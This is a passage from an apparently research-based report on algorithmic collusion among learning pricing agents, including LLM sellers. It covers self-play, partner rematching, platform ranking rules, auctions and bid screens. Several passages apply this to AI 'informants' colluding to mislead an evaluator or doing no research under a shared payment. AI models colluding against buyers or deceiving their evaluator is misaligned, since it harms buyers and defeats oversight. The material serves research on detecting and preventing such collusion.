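In Calvano and colleagues' market, a seller that cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.62 gains about 0.03 in that round, but its rival loses about 0.08. A seller trained on its own profit therefore has a reason to make the cut. Sellers trained on their total profit have no such reason, because the cut lowers the total. Like informants with a combined reward, they do best by colluding, and they need no threats, memory or patience to stay at the monopoly price. The pricing experiments keep rewards separate, so this conclusion rests on arithmetic and has not been tested in them, but it is hard to see why it would fail.

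Rewarding each agent only for its own profit can lead to low prices, even when the agents are copies of one model. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, used reinforcement learning to train small language models to set prices in the same market. In self-play, both sellers were copies of the model being trained, and each price a copy set was rewarded only for that copy's own profit in that round and later ones. Before training, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters charged far more than the monopoly price. Within 50 training updates, its price fell to about the competitive level.

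This is encouraging for a developer who wants to train copies of one model as informants. However, the model had learned only to add 0.5 to its cost, which happens to be close to the competitive margin of 0.47. It ignored a rival's price cuts, and it added the same 0.5 when the researchers multiplied all prices and costs by ten. In a simulated securities market, self-play taught the model to place orders exactly equal to the asset's value, whatever the other trader did. At one level of noise trading, this rule happened to earn about as much as a cartel would.

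### Agents matched with strangers

If training gives each seller a collusive strategy, that strategy should still work with a new partner. Calvano and colleagues gave some of their sellers new partners in 2020, but let them keep learning. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, switched learning off to test how well a trained seller's strategy carries over to a new market. They argued that firms would have to train their programs in simulations, because learning took over two million rounds on average and sellers can lose money while they experiment. In the real market, each program would then face a competitor it had not trained with.

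Eschenbaum and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learners with 20 available prices at eight cost levels. They then put one seller from each of two separate training runs in the same market and had both follow their Q-tables without updating them. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* later repeated the test with 2,000 random matchings. The table gives profit gains, except in the last row, which gives prices on the same scale.

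| Study | With the training partner | With a stranger, learning off | With a stranger, learning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | 0.85 | Not tested | About 0.20, then a partial recovery |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues | 0.70 to 0.87 | About 0 | High again after many rounds |
| *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* | 0.67 | 0.13 | Not tested |

Collusion collapsed because a seller's table is reliable only for the situations that arose often with its original partner. With a new partner, the seller soon faces other situations, for which the table's estimates are poor. In the later study, sellers from pairs that had settled on the same price did just as badly when matched with each other (0.14), so agreeing on a price beforehand would not have been enough.

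In Eschenbaum and colleagues' tests, the index fell by 72 percent on average when the stranger's costs also differed from the original partner's. The drop was smaller than with equal costs because the seller with lower costs often still earned high profits.

Further learning can restore collusion, but slowly. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, sellers paired with new rivals needed tens of thousands of rounds to coordinate again. If a round lasted five minutes, 30,000 rounds would take about three and a half months, during which buyers would pay less.

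Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that collusion could survive a change of partner without further learning if each seller saw only its own last price and so could not respond to its rival. In markets with higher costs, these sellers still earned well above the competitive profit, and they earned almost as much with sellers of the same design that they hadn't trained with. With less information, they had learned simpler strategies that were not specific to one partner. The researchers conclude that the main danger may be firms coordinating on how they design their algorithms. They wouldn't necessarily need an explicit agreement, because pricing specialists at rival firms may know a good deal about each other's work.

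### Changing partners during training

A developer or market operator could also change the agents' partners repeatedly while they are learning. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) tested this in a randomised experiment with preregistered main predictions. Four agents traded in pairs for 8,000 rounds, in 16 markets at once. In half of the runs, each agent kept the same partner throughout. In the other half, the researchers re-paired the agents at random about every 50 rounds. Each agent contained a small language model, but a small Q-learning table set the prices.

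Keeping the same partner raised the average profit gain during training by 0.27, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.35. The effect was positive in all 20 comparisons between matched runs, and it also appeared in 25 further sets of runs with plain Q-learners. Re-pairing agents about every 200 rounds lowered profits as much as re-pairing them every 50.

Changing partners benefited buyers for longer when sellers couldn't see each other's prices. With hidden prices, the profit gain averaged 0.53 for sellers with fixed partners and 0.23 for those with changing partners, and the gap was 0.52 by the end of training. With visible prices, the final gap was 0.15, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They had not planned this comparison, but longer runs with plain Q-learners showed a similar pattern. After a million rounds, the gap was 0.77 with hidden prices and 0.22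 with visible ones.

Without a memory, the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues earned close to the competitive profit. Yet with fixed partners, the sellers of Arslan and colleagues kept prices high even when prices were hidden and they couldn't retaliate. One possible reason is the spontaneous coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza described, which depends on both sellers learning from the same rounds. Changing partners would break this link. Consistent with this, the effect of changing partners disappeared when there were only two agents, since re-pairing always gave them the same partner. It also disappeared among learners that update their estimates for prices they didn't charge. But the effect might instead arise because a seller that meets several rivals learns the best response to their average behaviour, and the tests could not fully rule this out.

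Random experimentation can also break up coordination that doesn't depend on threats. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) studies learners that ignore their rivals. Two identical learners always end up colluding if they choose prices without randomness, but they do not collude in the long run if they never stop experimenting at random. When Arslan and colleagues kept a minimum level of experimentation throughout training, the effect of fixed partners fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

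Shuffling partners could also help among informants if a developer trains several separate models. Shuffling copies of one model changes nothing, because they all have the same parameters and have learned from the same conversations. For the same reason, a fresh copy is not a newcomer the way a seller from another training run is.

Changing partners may also teach agents to collude with anyone. Among the plain Q-learners in the million-round runs with visible prices, sellers that changed partners were the most likely to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices and then raising them again. This might be a punishment that works on any partner, although part of it may be an ordinary reaction to a cheaper competitor.

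The evidence on language models is more mixed. Arslan and colleagues showed untrained Qwen2.5 models their own recent results but not their rivals' prices. Keeping the same partners, rather than changing them every round, raised the profit gain by 0.38 for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 0.55 for one with 14 billion. The effect was inconsistent when the models could see their rivals' prices. Mistral and OLMo models charged high prices whether or not their partners changed.

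### What different training partners teach

Agents trained with one partner often perform badly with others, and a common solution is to train them with a varied population of partners. A seller trained this way would be less able to rely on one partner's habits, but it might learn a form of collusion that works with many partners.

Tran and Yu provide some relevant evidence, although they used only one type of training partner at a time. In some runs, their model trained against a program that copied the model's last price (tit-for-tat). In others, it trained against a cheater that undercut the monopoly price by 10 to 25 percent in about half of the rounds. After training, they matched the model with a copy of itself. To test whether the copies enforced a high price, they duplicated the running market, forced one seller in the duplicate to cut its price by 10 percent, and compared how the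 rival behaved in the two versions.

| Training partner | What the model usually learned | Typical price between copies | Response to a 10 percent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Add a fixed amount to cost | 1.50 | None |
| Tit-for-tat | Keep the price high | 2.00 | None |
| Cheater | Copy the rival's last price | 2.00 | Match the cut in full |

Copies that charged 2.00 earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. Those trained against tit-for-tat had learned not to cut their own prices, but they had not learned to punish cuts, so a seller that undercut them would have profited. Those trained against the cheater made undercutting unprofitable in only four of nine runs, and narrowly in two of those. A price cut of up to 5 percent was profitable even when the other copy matched it. In two runs, the copies undercut each other into a price war.

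Neither of the models that set high prices had trained against a copy of itself. A firm could therefore train a pricing agent alone, against a simulated competitor, and find that it colludes when a real competitor uses the same model. Preventing firms from training their agents together would not remove this risk.

The model also never learned to respond to the cheater with a price war, although this would have deterred the cheater and earned more than matching its cuts. The model rarely tried this response, starting a price war in only 5 to 23 of about 40,000 replies to the cheater in each run. The researchers then replaced one reply in ten with a price war and trained the model as if it had chosen those replies itself. The model learned to start price wars in all four runs, but in three of them it did so only in situations similar to those where the researchers had forced one.

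Informants might need similar help learning to correct each other. Once misleading reports became rare, a developer could add some to training, along with corrections, so that the informants kept practising. They might still fail to correct unfamiliar kinds of deception.

No experiment here trains sellers against a population of learning rivals. Tran and Yu mention that such training might lead to other strategies. Mixing models did not reliably lower prices in the markets Lee studied. But Lee's sellers had not trained against each other, so those results don't show whether variety in training would help.

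### A warning, a penalty and a newcomer

A regulator could also try to influence agents that are already setting prices, without changing how they are trained. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three ways of doing this with DeepSeek-V3.1, a language model given instructions but no training in the market. The experiment used the market and the two prompt wordings from Fish and colleagues. Garra ran seven markets for each combination of wording and intervention, and averaged prices over the last 50 of 300 rounds.

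The first intervention warned the agents in the prompt that the market was being monitored. The second subtracted a penalty from each seller's profit. In every round, the penalty was the seller's accumulated overcharges multiplied by a probability of detection estimated from the average price. The agents saw only the reduced profit, and Garra found no clear sign in their written plans that they had noticed the penalty. The third intervention added a seller that charged a random price, centred on the competitive price for two sellers.

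| Intervention | Competitive price | Average price, first wording | Average price, second wording | Markets above the competitive price, first wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.47 | 1.73 | 1.40 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.45 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty | 1.47 | 1.51 | 1.43 | 3 of 7 |
| Random-price entrant | 1.38 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 0 of 7 |

With the first wording, prices fell under every intervention. With the second, prices were below the competitive level without an intervention and rose slightly under the warning and the penalty. Garra reports that the difference between the two wordings was statistically significant without an intervention but not under the warning or the penalty. With only seven markets in each group, this is weak evidence that either intervention worked. Comparing prices with and without each intervention would have been a more direct test.

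The penalty seems promising because it took only about 5 percent of the sellers' profit with the first wording, yet their average price came close to the competitive level. But the formula uses the competitive and monopoly prices, which a regulator would have to estimate in a real market. The experiment also doesn't show how sellers would behave if they learned from the penalty over thousands of rounds. They might learn to compete, or learn to set prices that the formula fails to penalise.

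Garra's results don't show whether the interventions would work with new rivals that respond to the market. The entrant never learned or adjusted its price, so the other sellers could not draw it into collusion. Its presence also reduced what they could gain by colluding. Garra's figures imply that the most profitable joint price for the two original sellers fell from 1.93 to about 1.56. The low prices could therefore come from ordinary competition as much as from disrupted coordination. The open-entry argument for informants also depends on newcomers acting independently, which this experiment guaranteed.

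Rematching has better experimental support than penalties or varied populations, though the registered experiment covers only one kind of simulated market. The penalty has worked in a small trial with one untrained model. So far, only arguments support the claims that training with such a penalty would teach agents to compete and that varied populations would discourage collusion.

The measures also require control over different parts of a market. An online platform that assigns trading partners could rematch them, but nobody can rematch neighbouring petrol stations. Training agents with a varied population requires control over their training, which the developer of a market of informants would have but a regulator of competing firms normally wouldn't.

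### Platform rules that adapt to the sellers

An online marketplace can also affect prices by deciding which sellers its customers see. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to find a rule for making this decision. The platform is the leader, which sets the rule first, and the sellers are followers that adapt to it, so the platform has to choose its rule based on how sellers will behave once they have adapted.

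The rule sets a maximum price and hides any seller that charges more. In the simpler version, the maximum is the same whatever the sellers do. In the other version, a neural network sets it after seeing the current prices. Each cycle of training has four steps:

1. The platform keeps its rule fixed while two Q-learning sellers adapt to it for 50,000 rounds.
2. The researchers stop the sellers from learning or experimenting.
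3. The platform earns a reward in each of the next 30 rounds equal to the consumer surplus, a measure of how much buyers gain from being able to purchase the goods.
4. The platform updates its rule, and the sellers start experimenting again.

The researchers repeated this for 50 million rounds, or about 1,000 cycles. Without the delay before the reward, the platform earned a reward in every round, while the sellers were still adapting, and its rules did no better than the best hand-written rule in the comparison.

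With the full procedure, both versions brought consumer surplus close to the maximum of about 0.94. Consumer surplus reaches that maximum when both sellers charge about 1.24, the lowest available price above their cost of 1. The researchers' formula gives about 0.72 at the usual competitive price of 1.47 and 0.33 at the monopoly price. The learned rules did better than ordinary competition because they worked as price caps.

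A price cap can fail if costs change. When Brero and colleagues raised the sellers' costs after training, the fixed cap left buyers with no surplus. To make the flexible rule more robust, they replaced the sellers' prices with random ones in about 40 percent of the rounds that determined the platform's reward. The resulting rule accepted higher prices when costs were higher and still limited collusion at the original cost.

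Training also worked when the platform could not see the sellers' tables and when sellers restarted experimenting at different times. But the market had only two sellers and five prices, and the sellers were still choosing randomly about 60 percent of the time when the researchers stopped their learning. They suggest that longer training cycles would remove the need to stop the sellers' experiments artificially.

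An evaluator could in principle train its payment rule for informants in the same way, but it would need a reliable measure of how good its decisions were to use as the reward in the third step. The platform could calculate such a measure from prices and the number of sellers on display. An evaluator that depends on informants to judge its decisions has no measure that simple.

The platform's goal must also be to help buyers. In the simulations of *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), AI agents shop on behalf of consumers and are influenced by how a platform ranks products. Consumer surplus was 0.303 when the platform ranked products by quality. It fell to 0.222 when the platform learned to favour sellers that bid more for a good position, and to 0.191 when the sellers also learned to exploit the shopping agents. When only the sellers learned, surplus rose from 0.303 to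 0.333, because sellers with better products tended to promote them more heavily and the platform still ranked by quality.

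## Which market rules make collusion unprofitable?

Brero and colleagues trained a platform to find a rule, but a market operator can also derive one from the theory of collusion. Sellers keep a high price when they would gain little by cutting it, rivals can see a cut and punish it quickly, and only a few sellers share the profit. An operator may be able to change each of these conditions.

### Making a price cut pay more

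On an online platform, a price cut attracts only the buyers who see it, and the platform decides which offers they see. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020) propose showing buyers only the cheapest sellers, a rule they call price-directed prominence. A seller that prices just below its rivals then gets their place on the page as well as some of their customers. Amazon's "buy box" works in a similar way. According to the paper's September 2020 draft, it features one seller of each product, chosen largely by price, and that seller may receive 80 percent or more of demand.

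Steering buyers toward cheaper sellers makes cheating on a collusive price only slightly more tempting. In the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues, the critical discount factor, which measures how patient sellers must be to sustain collusion, rises from about 0.40 to 0.50 if buyers see only the cheaper seller. If sellers are too impatient to collude, they compete to be shown until the price falls to cost, and buyers gain as long as the platform shows more than about 37 percent of the products. If they are patient enough to collude, buyers always lose, because the price falls too little to make up for the smaller choice.

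Johnson and colleagues tested the rule on pairs of Q-learners with a discount factor of 0.95. Without it, the sellers settled at an average price of 1.68, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. When the platform showed every buyer only the cheaper seller, prices fell by 7 percent, but consumer surplus also fell by about 7 percent.

The demand formula shows why. Having a second, equally priced product to choose from is worth as much to a buyer as a price cut of μ ln 2, where μ measures how much the products differ. Here μ is 0.25, so the price had to fall by 0.17 to compensate buyers for the lost product, but it fell by only about 0.12. In a market with more similar products (μ = 0.05), the lost choice was worth only about 0.03 and prices fell by about 0.14 (8 percent), so consumer surplus rose by 35 percent.

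The results also depended on how the sellers learned. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, with the rule applied to 70 percent of buyers. Consumer surplus rose in 83 percent of the combinations when products were similar, but in only 13 percent when products differed more. Less patient sellers behaved more competitively, as the theory predicts. At a discount factor of 0.85, buyers gained even when products differed more, as long as the platform applied the rule to at least 73 percent of buyers.

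### Protecting a seller that has cut its price

Simple steering lets a rival take the position back in the next round, so punishment is as quick as before. A platform could instead guarantee a price-cutter its position for several rounds. Seven protected rounds are enough to break an agreement between two sellers with a discount factor of 0.9, according to the lag formula in the first section. More patient sellers require more rounds, 14 at a discount factor of 0.95 and 69 at 0.99. Programs that reprice every few minutes are in effect extremely patient, so fixed protection would have to last a great many rounds.

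Johnson and colleagues' second rule, dynamic price-directed prominence, avoids the need to choose a number. The featured seller keeps its position until it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. Suppose that in the two-seller example this margin is half the monopoly price, and that the number of buyers doesn't depend on the price. A seller that undercuts slightly takes the full 100 in that round. It can then drop to half the monopoly price and earn 50 in every later round, because a rival would have to charge less than zero to displace it. Colluding would have earned it 50 in every round, including the first, so cheating is more profitable however patient the sellers are. Either seller could do this, so no agreement gives both of them enough to comply, and the theory predicts a price equal to cost.

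The rule lowered prices in the simulations, but not to cost. In the market with more varied products, it worked best when the platform applied it to 96 percent of buyers. Prices were then about 18 percent lower than with no rule, and consumer surplus was 25 percent higher. In the market with more similar products, prices fell by about 15 percent and consumer surplus rose by 75 percent. The price there was still about 1.48, far above the competitive price of 1.10, and the percentage gain in surplus was large partly because surplus was so low without the rule.

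Some of the shortfall arose because the sellers' programs learned from the previous round's prices without seeing which seller held the protected position. When the researchers added this information, the best gain in consumer surplus in the first market rose from 25 to 50 percent. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a platform should explain such a rule to sellers so that they can design their programs to account for it.

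In theory, any margin of protection above a certain size works equally well, but in the simulations buyers also did worse when the margin was too large. A protected seller could then charge a wide range of prices without losing its position, and an unprotected seller could cut its price substantially and still get no customers, so neither learned much from trying a different price.

A large margin also makes it harder for a cheaper newcomer to displace the featured seller. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest's 2023 *Supplement to “Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms”* analyses a version in which this protection from rivals lapses at random. If it lapses on average in one round out of ten, every seller regularly gets a chance to compete on equal terms. For any given level of seller patience, the price still falls to cost if the margin is large enough and the protection lapses rarely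 enough.

The published article, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), still concludes that for buyers to gain, the rules may have to take past prices into account and treat sellers unequally. Such rules make it harder for the programs to divide the profit by taking turns serving customers.

### Limiting how often sellers reprice

A regulator that can't control what buyers see might slow retaliation against price cuts by limiting how often sellers can change prices. As the first section showed, slower repricing makes collusion harder among many sellers, but limiting changes to once a week would make little difference with only two or three sellers.

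In a model by Alexander MacKay and Zach Brown, prices rise when one seller can reprice more often than another, even if nobody colludes. The slower seller knows that its rival will respond to whatever price it sets, so it gains little by undercutting. It therefore sets a high price, and the faster seller charges somewhat less.

Suppose one seller in Calvano and colleagues' market has to commit to a price, the other can respond immediately, and each maximises its own profit. The slow seller's best price is about 1.64, and the fast seller responds with about 1.55, both above the competitive price of 1.47. The slow seller earns 0.24 per round and the fast one 0.30, compared with 0.22 each if they set prices simultaneously.

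*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that antitrust law cannot solve this problem, because one firm with a superior algorithm can raise prices without colluding. Applying the same limit to how often each seller can change prices could help by removing the faster seller's advantage. But it would also delay price cuts when costs fall, and a shared timetable can make it easier for rivals to monitor each other, as may have happened among petrol stations in Western Australia.

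### Hiding prices from rivals, and from buyers

A rival can't punish a price cut it doesn't notice. George Stigler based his theory of collusion on this point in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964). He argued that secret price cuts are the main threat to a cartel, and that public tenders help cartels because publishing every bid immediately shows members who has cheated. A buyer can make cheating on a cartel safer by keeping losing bids secret.

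Edward Green and Robert Porter extended the idea in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). In their model, firms see only the market price, which can fall because a firm has cheated or because demand is weak. The firms start a temporary price war whenever the price falls below a certain level, much as the speculators studied by Dou and colleagues responded to large price movements.

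These price wars make collusion less profitable even when they don't end it. Suppose two sellers with a discount factor of 0.9 see only their own sales, and one round in ten has no buyers. A one-round war after each round without sales is too short to deter cheating, but a two-round war is long enough. Collusion is then worth about 384 to each seller, 15 percent less than the 450 it would be worth if they could see each other's prices. Buyers pay only cost during the wars.

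Secrecy does less where something other than threats keeps prices high, as among the fixed partners that Arslan and colleagues studied. It can also harm buyers, who need to compare prices. Suppose half of the buyers in the two-seller example can see only one seller's price, and each seller has an equal share of them. Each seller can now earn at least 25 per round by charging the monopoly price to the buyers who see only its price, so total profit under competition is 50 instead of zero. A price-cutter now earns 75 in the round of the cut instead of 100, but a price war leaves it with 25 per round instead of nothing. The critical discount factor is therefore still 1/2, and collusion is no harder to sustain.

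Friedler, Fu and colleagues (2025) show in *Price Stability and Improved Buyer Utility with Presentation Design* that when a platform makes one seller easier to find than the others, buyers' surplus sometimes rises as sellers become harder to inspect. But in general, a regulator would want to hide prices from rivals while keeping them visible to buyers. This is difficult in a shop or on a website, where a rival can look up a price like any customer. It is easier in auctions and private negotiations, where the operator controls who sees each bid.

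### First-price and second-price auctions

The winner of a first-price auction pays its own bid, while the winner of a second-price auction pays the second-highest bid. When two bidders value the item equally and compete fully, the seller earns nearly the item's full value in both formats. Learning programs can behave very differently in the two formats.

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, had two Q-learners bid for an item worth 1 to each of them, with bids from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The programs had no memory of past auctions except through their estimates, so they couldn't have learned to punish each other. Each format had 1,000 runs of a million auctions. Average revenue was 0.95 in second-price auctions and 0.24 in first-price ones.

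The low bids come from a cycle that the researchers compare to the spontaneous coupling of Banchio and Mantegazza. In a first-price auction, it might go as follows:

1. Both programs bid 0.30. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average.
2. One tries 0.40, wins every auction and earns 0.60.
3. The other now earns nothing, so it tries different bids and eventually also bids 0.40. Each then earns only 0.30.
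4. Both programs still have a higher estimate for a bid of 0.30 from the time when it earned them 0.35, so they return to it.

The winner of a first-price auction gains by lowering its bid until it is just above its rival's. This incentive keeps both programs trying low bids whenever their bids stop matching. In a second-price auction, the winner's bid doesn't affect what it pays, so it gains nothing by bidding lower. If one program lowers its bid from 0.95, the other has no reason to do the same.

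Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several other explanations. Bids also stayed high in mixed formats where the price depended mostly on the losing bid, even though these formats lack the simplicity of a second-price auction, in which bidding one's true value is never worse than any other bid. Limiting the programs to small changes in their bids made little difference. When both programs started at 0.40, they moved up to the competitive bid in the second-price format but stayed low in the first-price one. When the researchers added an artificial push towards lower bids, bids settled below the competitive level in both formats.

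After each auction, the auctioneer can also tell bidders the lowest bid that would have won. A program can then calculate what every possible bid would have earned. In step 3 above, it would calculate that 0.30 earns nothing against a rival bidding 0.40, lower its estimate for 0.30, and stop returning to that bid. With this feedback, revenue in first-price auctions rose close to the competitive level. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its Ad Manager auctions to the first-price format.

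This seems to contradict Stigler's advice to keep bids secret. The feedback helps programs that haven't learned that a higher bid is profitable, provided they use it, but it could also help more sophisticated bidders detect and punish cheating. An auctioneer would need to know which of these problems it has.

Later work shows that the difference between first- and second-price auctions depends on the bidding software. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that the low bids in Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auctions depended on how the programs' estimates were set up. In the original experiment, those estimates started higher than any profit the programs could earn.

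*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023; last revised March 2026) made a broader comparison, varying many features of the auctions and programs at once. With Q-learners and constant values, the auction format had almost no effect on average. The earlier result could still be right, because an average over many settings can hide a large effect in one of them. Second-price auctions earned more with two other kinds of learning program, which used information about each auction to choose their bids.

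The result reversed for budget-pacing programs, which spread an advertiser's fixed budget over many auctions: the auctioneer earned more from them in first-price auctions. Rawat says these programs dominate the main advertising platforms, so a platform that switched to second-price auctions because of experiments with Q-learners could lose revenue. Budget-pacing programs also bid low to save money, which can look like collusion in auction data.

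### Adding independent competitors

In Rawat's simulations, the number of bidders affected revenue more reliably than the auction format did. Going from the low to the high number of bidders raised revenue in all six experiments, and in five of them the increase was about 11 to 29 percent of average revenue. When budgets were limited, however, their tightness mattered more than the number of bidders. Banchio and Skrzypacz also found that adding a third bidder raised revenue in first-price auctions but did not eliminate the low bids.

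With more sellers, a price-cutter's position also needs protecting for less time, because collusion among them survives only shorter lags. In Johnson and colleagues' simulations with three sellers, the dynamic rule raised consumer surplus in 98 percent of the combinations of learning settings, while simple steering raised it in none.

Adding sellers makes collusion harder only if each one sets its own prices. Ten accounts controlled by one company add no competitors, and ten shops that use one supplier's pricing program may not add many. A platform could do more to weaken collusion by attracting independent sellers than by increasing the number of listings. But independent sellers can still reach the monopoly price, as three LLM agents did in experiments by Keppo and colleagues.

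### Fixing the group's total payment

A buyer that writes its own contracts can also keep its total payment the same whatever the group reports, so that coordinated lies don't earn the group more money. Economists study such schemes as collusion-proof mechanism design.

Suppose a buyer needs one of two suppliers to do a job. Each supplier's cost is 20 or 40 with equal probability, and only that supplier knows which. The buyer could hold a second-price auction, in which the lower bidder gets the job and receives the other's bid. If both costs are 20, honest suppliers each bid 20 and the winner makes no profit. If they collude, one bids 40, the other receives 40 for the job, and they share the profit of 20.

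The buyer could instead always pay the two suppliers 35 in total and give the job to whichever reports the lower cost, choosing at random if they report the same cost. If the reports match, each supplier receives 17.5. If they differ, the supplier that reports 20 receives 32.5 and the other receives 2.5.

| Actual costs | Second-price auction, honest | Second-price auction, colluding | Fixed total |
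|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 20 | 40 | 35 |
| 20 and 40 | 40 | 40 | 35 |
| 40 and 40 | 40 | 40 | 35 |
| Average payment by the buyer | 35 | 40 | 35 |

Each supplier still has a reason to be honest if it expects the other to be. A supplier with a cost of 20 expects a profit of 10 from an honest report and 5 from claiming a cost of 40. A supplier with a cost of 40 expects to break even if it is honest and to lose 5 if it claims a cost of 20. Together, the two suppliers earn 35 minus the cost of the job, so their joint profit is highest when the cheaper supplier gets the job, which honest reports already achieve. The buyer pays no more on average than it would in an honest auction.

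Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort developed much of the general theory in papers from 1997 and 2000. In their models, the colluding group has its own problem, because its members may lie to each other about their private information. Yeon-Koo Che and Jinwoo Kim showed in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (2006) that in many settings the buyer can do as well as if collusion were impossible.

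The scheme makes three strong assumptions: the buyer knows how likely each cost is, the suppliers care only about their average profit, and they accept the contract before they share information. If both costs are 40, the suppliers lose 5 between them, so they would refuse the job if they could compare costs beforehand. Copies of one AI model with the same information could easily agree to refuse. Che and Kim's *Optimal Collusion-Proof Auctions* (2009) covers bidders that can also collude over whether to take part, and finds that the seller should set a higher minimum price than it would without collusion.

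A fixed total also doesn't stop a smaller coalition from gaining at the expense of outsiders, as Chun and Shachter found with competitive scoring rules.

The idea is harder to apply to informants. The suppliers in the example bear the cost of the job, so even as a group they prefer the cheaper supplier to do it. Informants who share a fixed total payment earn the same amount as a group whether they help the evaluator or mislead it. If research takes effort, they do best by agreeing to do none. The evaluator would need to make the total depend on a measure of quality that the group cannot manipulate, such as spot checks against known answers.

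### When the platform gains from high prices

Steering rules rely on the platform wanting low prices, and whether it does depends partly on how it charges sellers. A platform that collects a fixed fee per sale benefits when lower prices increase sales, but one that takes a share of revenue may earn less. In the main simulations by Johnson and colleagues, both steering rules reduced revenue per shopper.

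Low prices might make up for this by attracting more shoppers. With two sellers and similar products, the dynamic rule would pay for itself if each 1 percent rise in consumer surplus brought in about 0.3 percent more shoppers. With more varied products, each 1 percent rise would have to bring in 2 percent more. The supplement by Johnson and colleagues shows that in the extreme case where sellers have almost no costs, a platform interested only in its share of revenue loses from both rules, because prices fall almost to zero.

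A platform can also use prominence to keep prices up. Friedler and colleagues show that giving one seller prominence can stabilise prices, at any of a range of levels, in a market where sellers would otherwise keep undercutting each other. *The Limits of Search Algorithms* (2025) analyses a ranking rule that specifies a price for each seller and demotes any seller that departs from it. Specifying the lowest price is best for buyers and worst for the sellers' total profit. A platform that shared in this profit could specify a high price, and the threat of demotion would deter sellers from undercutting it, as the threat of punishment does in a cartel.

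Sellers may pay a platform directly for prominence. In *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026), sellers offer the platform a commission on each sale, and the platform's profit rises with the probability that a favoured seller makes the sale. The platform therefore gains from being able to steer buyers, even if its recommendations don't suit them.

AI shopping agents could make steering easier. In the simulations in Felipe Affonso's *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, buyers lost most when the platform and the sellers both learned to exploit a shopping agent's biases. The two strategies reinforce each other, because a seller's manipulative product description has more effect near the top of the platform's list. Together they reduced consumer surplus by more than twice the sum of their separate effects.

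Affonso calls this collusion, but it falls outside the definition used here. The platform and the sellers don't see each other's strategies, and each gains from exploiting the agent whatever the other does. They have no agreement to break, so rules that reward cheating or delay punishment would have no effect.

The ranking matters more. In further simulations, Affonso fixed the weight that the ranking gave to sellers' payments. At weights of up to 67 percent, the sellers' efforts raised consumer surplus by 7 to 9 percent. When the ranking counted only payments and not quality, they lowered it by 69 percent. Affonso describes this as a switch that the platform controls, but tested no weights between 67 and 100 percent, so the harm could begin well below 100 percent.

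Most of the harm depended on the shopping agent favouring products near the top of the list. When this bias was removed, sellers' manipulation no longer hurt buyers. A shopping agent's developer might therefore protect buyers without the platform's cooperation, for example by having the agent read the listings in random order.

The simulated shopper is a formula based on biases that other studies have measured. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested real shopping agents and found that they favoured products the platform endorsed but penalised those marked as sponsored, and that no single position was best for every model. A platform might therefore find it harder to exploit several different agents at once than the single one in Affonso's simulation. A seller, however, could gain a significant share of the market by using an AI agent to make simple changes to its product descriptions.

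## How can collusion be detected from what agents do and say?

Regulators and platforms can't tell from high prices alone whether sellers are colluding. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, a price of 1.80 is close to the monopoly level, but it would be the competitive price if each unit cost 0.33 more to make and was worth 0.33 more to buyers. Poor learning can also raise prices, as it did among some Q-learners.

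Investigators can look for behaviour that would make no sense for a firm acting alone, whatever its costs. They can run different tests depending on whether they have the market's bids, one seller's records, the pricing program itself, or the reasoning a language model writes before it sets a price.

### Bids that a competing firm would change

*Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2021) studied auctions for public works in Japan, about 7,100 run by cities and 78,000 by a national ministry. Firms submit sealed bids, and the lowest bidder gets the job at the price it bid. The paper measured the gap between each bid and the lowest rival bid, and found that very few losing bids were just above the winning one.

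This is suspicious because a winner with no close rival could have asked for more. Suppose a firm bids 100 for every job and wins 30 auctions out of 100, and that it would have won 29.9 on average if it had bid 101. The higher bid would have raised its revenue from 3,000 to about 3,020 for slightly less work, so it would have been more profitable whatever the jobs cost. A competing firm should keep raising its bids until a further 1 percent increase would lose it at least about 1 percent of its wins. In parts of the Japanese data, the loss would have been close to zero.

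The test does not depend on what bidders know about their own costs or each other's, because a firm needs no extra information to raise all its bids by 1 percent.

Lower bids also looked attractive. Many losing bids were within 2 percent of the winning one, so cutting bids by 2 percent would have increased a firm's wins by 349 percent in the city auctions and 307 percent in the national ones. That would have been profitable for any firm with a margin above about 2.7 percent. A firm with a thinner margin would have had even more reason to raise its bids. If a job costs 97, bidding 101 instead of 100 raises the profit from winning it from 3 to 4. So it is hard to find a cost that explains why a firm neither raised nor lowered its bids. Chassang and colleagues found that the two tests revealed more together than separately.

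Other evidence links the pattern to collusion. The pattern was much weaker among bids below 80 percent of the reserve price, the most the buyer would pay, than among those above 90 percent. Japan's competition authority accused four groups of firms in the national data of rigging bids. The pattern disappeared in three of the groups after the authority's investigation began. The exception was a group of concrete suppliers that at first denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for some time.

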